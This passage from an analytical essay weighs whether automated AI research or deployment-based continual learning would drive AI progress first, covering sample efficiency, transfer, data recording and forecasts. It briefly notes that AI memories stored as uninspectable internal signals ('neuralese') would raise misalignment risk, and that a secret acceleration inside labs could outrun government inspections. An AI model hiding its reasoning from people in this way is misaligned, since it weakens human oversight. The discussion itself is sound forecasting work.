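Reed thinks skill comes from practice, and as evidence he points to how uneven models are. One that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam might still be far from able to practise law, and might lose at tic-tac-toe. He also points out that laboratories now improve their models by buying practice environments one at a time. According to Mechanize, which makes them, an engineer may spend a week building one that fixes a single observed failure. If practice at one task carried over well to others, Reed would expect the laboratories to have shown it by now.

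Reed argues that for most jobs, the records a model would practise on do not exist. If there had never been an internet, companies would have had to pay people to produce all the examples AI learned to program from, which he guesses would have taken tens of billions of hours. Most other jobs are in that position now, so he thinks better sample efficiency would not help. He also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much, because much of what looks like better algorithms may really be better data.

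Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap either. An AI that builds practice tasks for a job it doesn't understand can't tell whether success at them means success at the job. Some of the facts it would need also don't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until they buy it or refuse, so no simulator can contain the answer. This follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets reveal knowledge that no planner holds. Reed's own example is the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, and the plan turns out to be useless about five minutes into the game.

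Reed expects a laboratory that tries to invent the perfect continual learner to fail for the same reason. Its AI researchers would need a varied set of real problems to compare learning methods, and they wouldn't have one. Their system would look superintelligent on their tests but not outside the laboratory, which he calls a Goodhart singularity. Real ability would come only through slow and expensive deployment, which he thinks would be great news.

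Forethought accepts that a network trained during a software intelligence explosion couldn't do every job straight away, but it distinguishes the trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master both. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was built for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people use it to study physics. So a laboratory doesn't need data from every job. It could build a system that learns as efficiently as a person and then let it learn the jobs.

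Forethought proposes that AI researchers look for such a method by developing it on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, and then testing it on very different ones, such as a complicated online game, specialist accounting software or an awkward government computer system. They would keep the methods that transferred and also check them on a few real jobs. Once they had a good learner, gathering enough data would no longer take decades. Forethought's plan to record 1,000 people in each job for four months depends on finding such a learner, as does its guess that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

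Forethought's essay also considers whether a shortage of data could stall the research itself. When AI first matches human researchers, it will rely on millions of human articles, tutorials and programs about present methods. Once it invents new methods, those sources will be out of date, and a few AI-written papers will not replace them. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. Improving training data will also get harder once the data has to be better than anything human experts can produce. Forethought expects these problems to make a software intelligence explosion take at most about twice as long. It argues that even if every step takes 50 per cent longer, each can still be shorter than the last.

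That last argument holds only if the handicap stays the same size. With an r of 1.4, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by 22 per cent with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, since every new method arrives without a large body of writing about it, but there is no evidence yet about methods that don't exist.

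Reed's argument is weakest where he concludes from missing records that AI must be deployed. Human workers produce those records every day, and someone only has to keep them. A screen recording of a clerk comparing delivery notes is the same evidence whether or not an AI works beside her. His point about markets applies much more to new products and negotiations than to invoices. Even with new products and negotiations, people also start without the data and learn by trying. An AI that learned as fast as they do would need some experience outside the laboratory, but perhaps only months of it, spread over many copies. Reed shows that broad skill requires contact with the world. How long that takes depends on sample efficiency, which he underweights.

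Forethought's examples of transfer are weaker evidence than they seem. AlphaZero moved from chess to Go, but it learned both by playing itself millions of times under exact rules, and bookkeeping can't be learned that way. Transformers moved from text to images, but they needed huge collections of images to do well. In both cases the method transferred but still needed a lot of data. The deployment loop needs a method that can learn from little data in new domains, and people are the only example Forethought gives. People's ability to learn many jobs is also less surprising than it looks, because employers design jobs that people can learn. There is no guarantee that an AI learner tuned on programming and mathematics could learn other jobs as efficiently.

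The recording plan has a smaller weakness. Four months of recordings from 1,000 people would cover many cases, but none longer than four months in full. They would show the firm's five-week wait for a supplier's statement, but not all of a two-year lawsuit. The company could record different lawsuits at different stages and add old files, but it would have to infer what the lawyers were thinking in the parts it missed.

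Researchers could test these competing claims before anyone automates AI research. They could take the learning method that needs the fewest examples on programming tasks and measure how many it needs on work it was not tuned for, such as accounting software or hospital notes. If it kept its advantage over ordinary methods, Forethought's central step would be much better supported. If the advantage shrank as the work became less like programming, Reed would be right that a laboratory needs varied real problems to build a general learner, and the research loop would have to wait for the deployment loop to supply them.

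### Which loop would come first

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's June 2025 post. He agreed with much of it but disagreed about when AI would learn on the job as well as a person. Patel gave even odds that this would happen by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's date was earlier because he expected AI to program better than any human by about early 2028 and then automate the rest of AI research, which would bring an advance that seemed likely in 2032 forward to later in 2028.

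That means fitting about four years of ordinary progress into less than one, so research would have to go at least four or five times as fast. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is well short of that, though it was measured more than a year before Kokotajlo's date. His argument also assumes that research on continual learning speeds up as much as research on algorithms in general. That is doubtful if a better learner has to be tested on work whose results take weeks to arrive.

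Greenblatt's dates were closer to Patel's, but like Kokotajlo, he expected AI to do all of AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. He expects methods such as building many practice environments to make up for poor sample efficiency. These methods are easiest to apply to research, because a laboratory can watch that work closely in its own offices. Laboratories have no similar advantage with the thousands of other jobs.

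If research comes first, the world might get very little warning. The acceleration would happen inside one or a few companies, and at the higher values of r the software could become a thousand times better within a few months. The quarterly inspections Patel proposes might then give a government only one inspection during that time. In a second, public stage, the new learner would go out and learn the jobs. Forethought guesses this would take a year, which is far faster than any of the cases calculated for a deployment loop that starts with today's models. Forethought also thinks the learner might need to store what it learns as internal signals instead of words, an approach researchers call neuralese. Greenblatt warned in his reply to Patel that this would greatly increase the risk of misaligned AI. Such memories would also be much harder for people to inspect than notes.

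If deployment comes first, progress is slower and easier to see. Copies would learn with methods that still need far more experience than people do, and in the middle case for the deployment loop, a copy became less than three times as productive in three years. Patel expected plenty of notice, because companies hurry to release new features and would release a broken early form of continual learning before a good one. Customers would complain and write about it. Workers would notice changes in their jobs, which would probably draw politicians' attention well before any system became superhuman. Regulators could also talk to customers and examine release notes and contracts. The weakness of deploying first is competition, since firms that learn from use have a reason to release early.

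Reed concludes that policy has put too much weight on how laboratories use AI internally, and that holders of data have more power than they realise. The second point holds under either order, because even Forethought's learner eventually needs the firms' data. The first is riskier, because a government that prepared only for slow deployment could discover an acceleration after it was over, while preparing for secret research and getting slow deployment would have wasted some effort.

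The third possibility is that both loops run together, which is closest to what the leading companies already do. They sell their models, learn from some of their users, spend the income on chips and use the same models for research. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the strengths of the separate loops add up, and progress accelerates by itself once the total exceeds 1. At 9 per cent a point, the research loop contributes about 0.6. Loops in which better AI brings in money, chips and data would then need to contribute only about 0.4 more, although neither kind of loop could sustain an acceleration alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower and have not yet estimated how strong they are.

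Each loop could also supply what the other lacks. Logs from many jobs would give researchers the varied real problems that Reed says they lack, and a better learning method would let each copy learn from less experience. Deployment in software companies would help first, because it teaches the skills AI research uses. Outsiders would see rising use and better models but would struggle to tell how much of the improvement came from customers' work and how much from unseen research. A regulator would need figures for both, such as how much faster research is going than a year ago and how much of each new version's gain disappears when the company leaves out the lessons from deployment.
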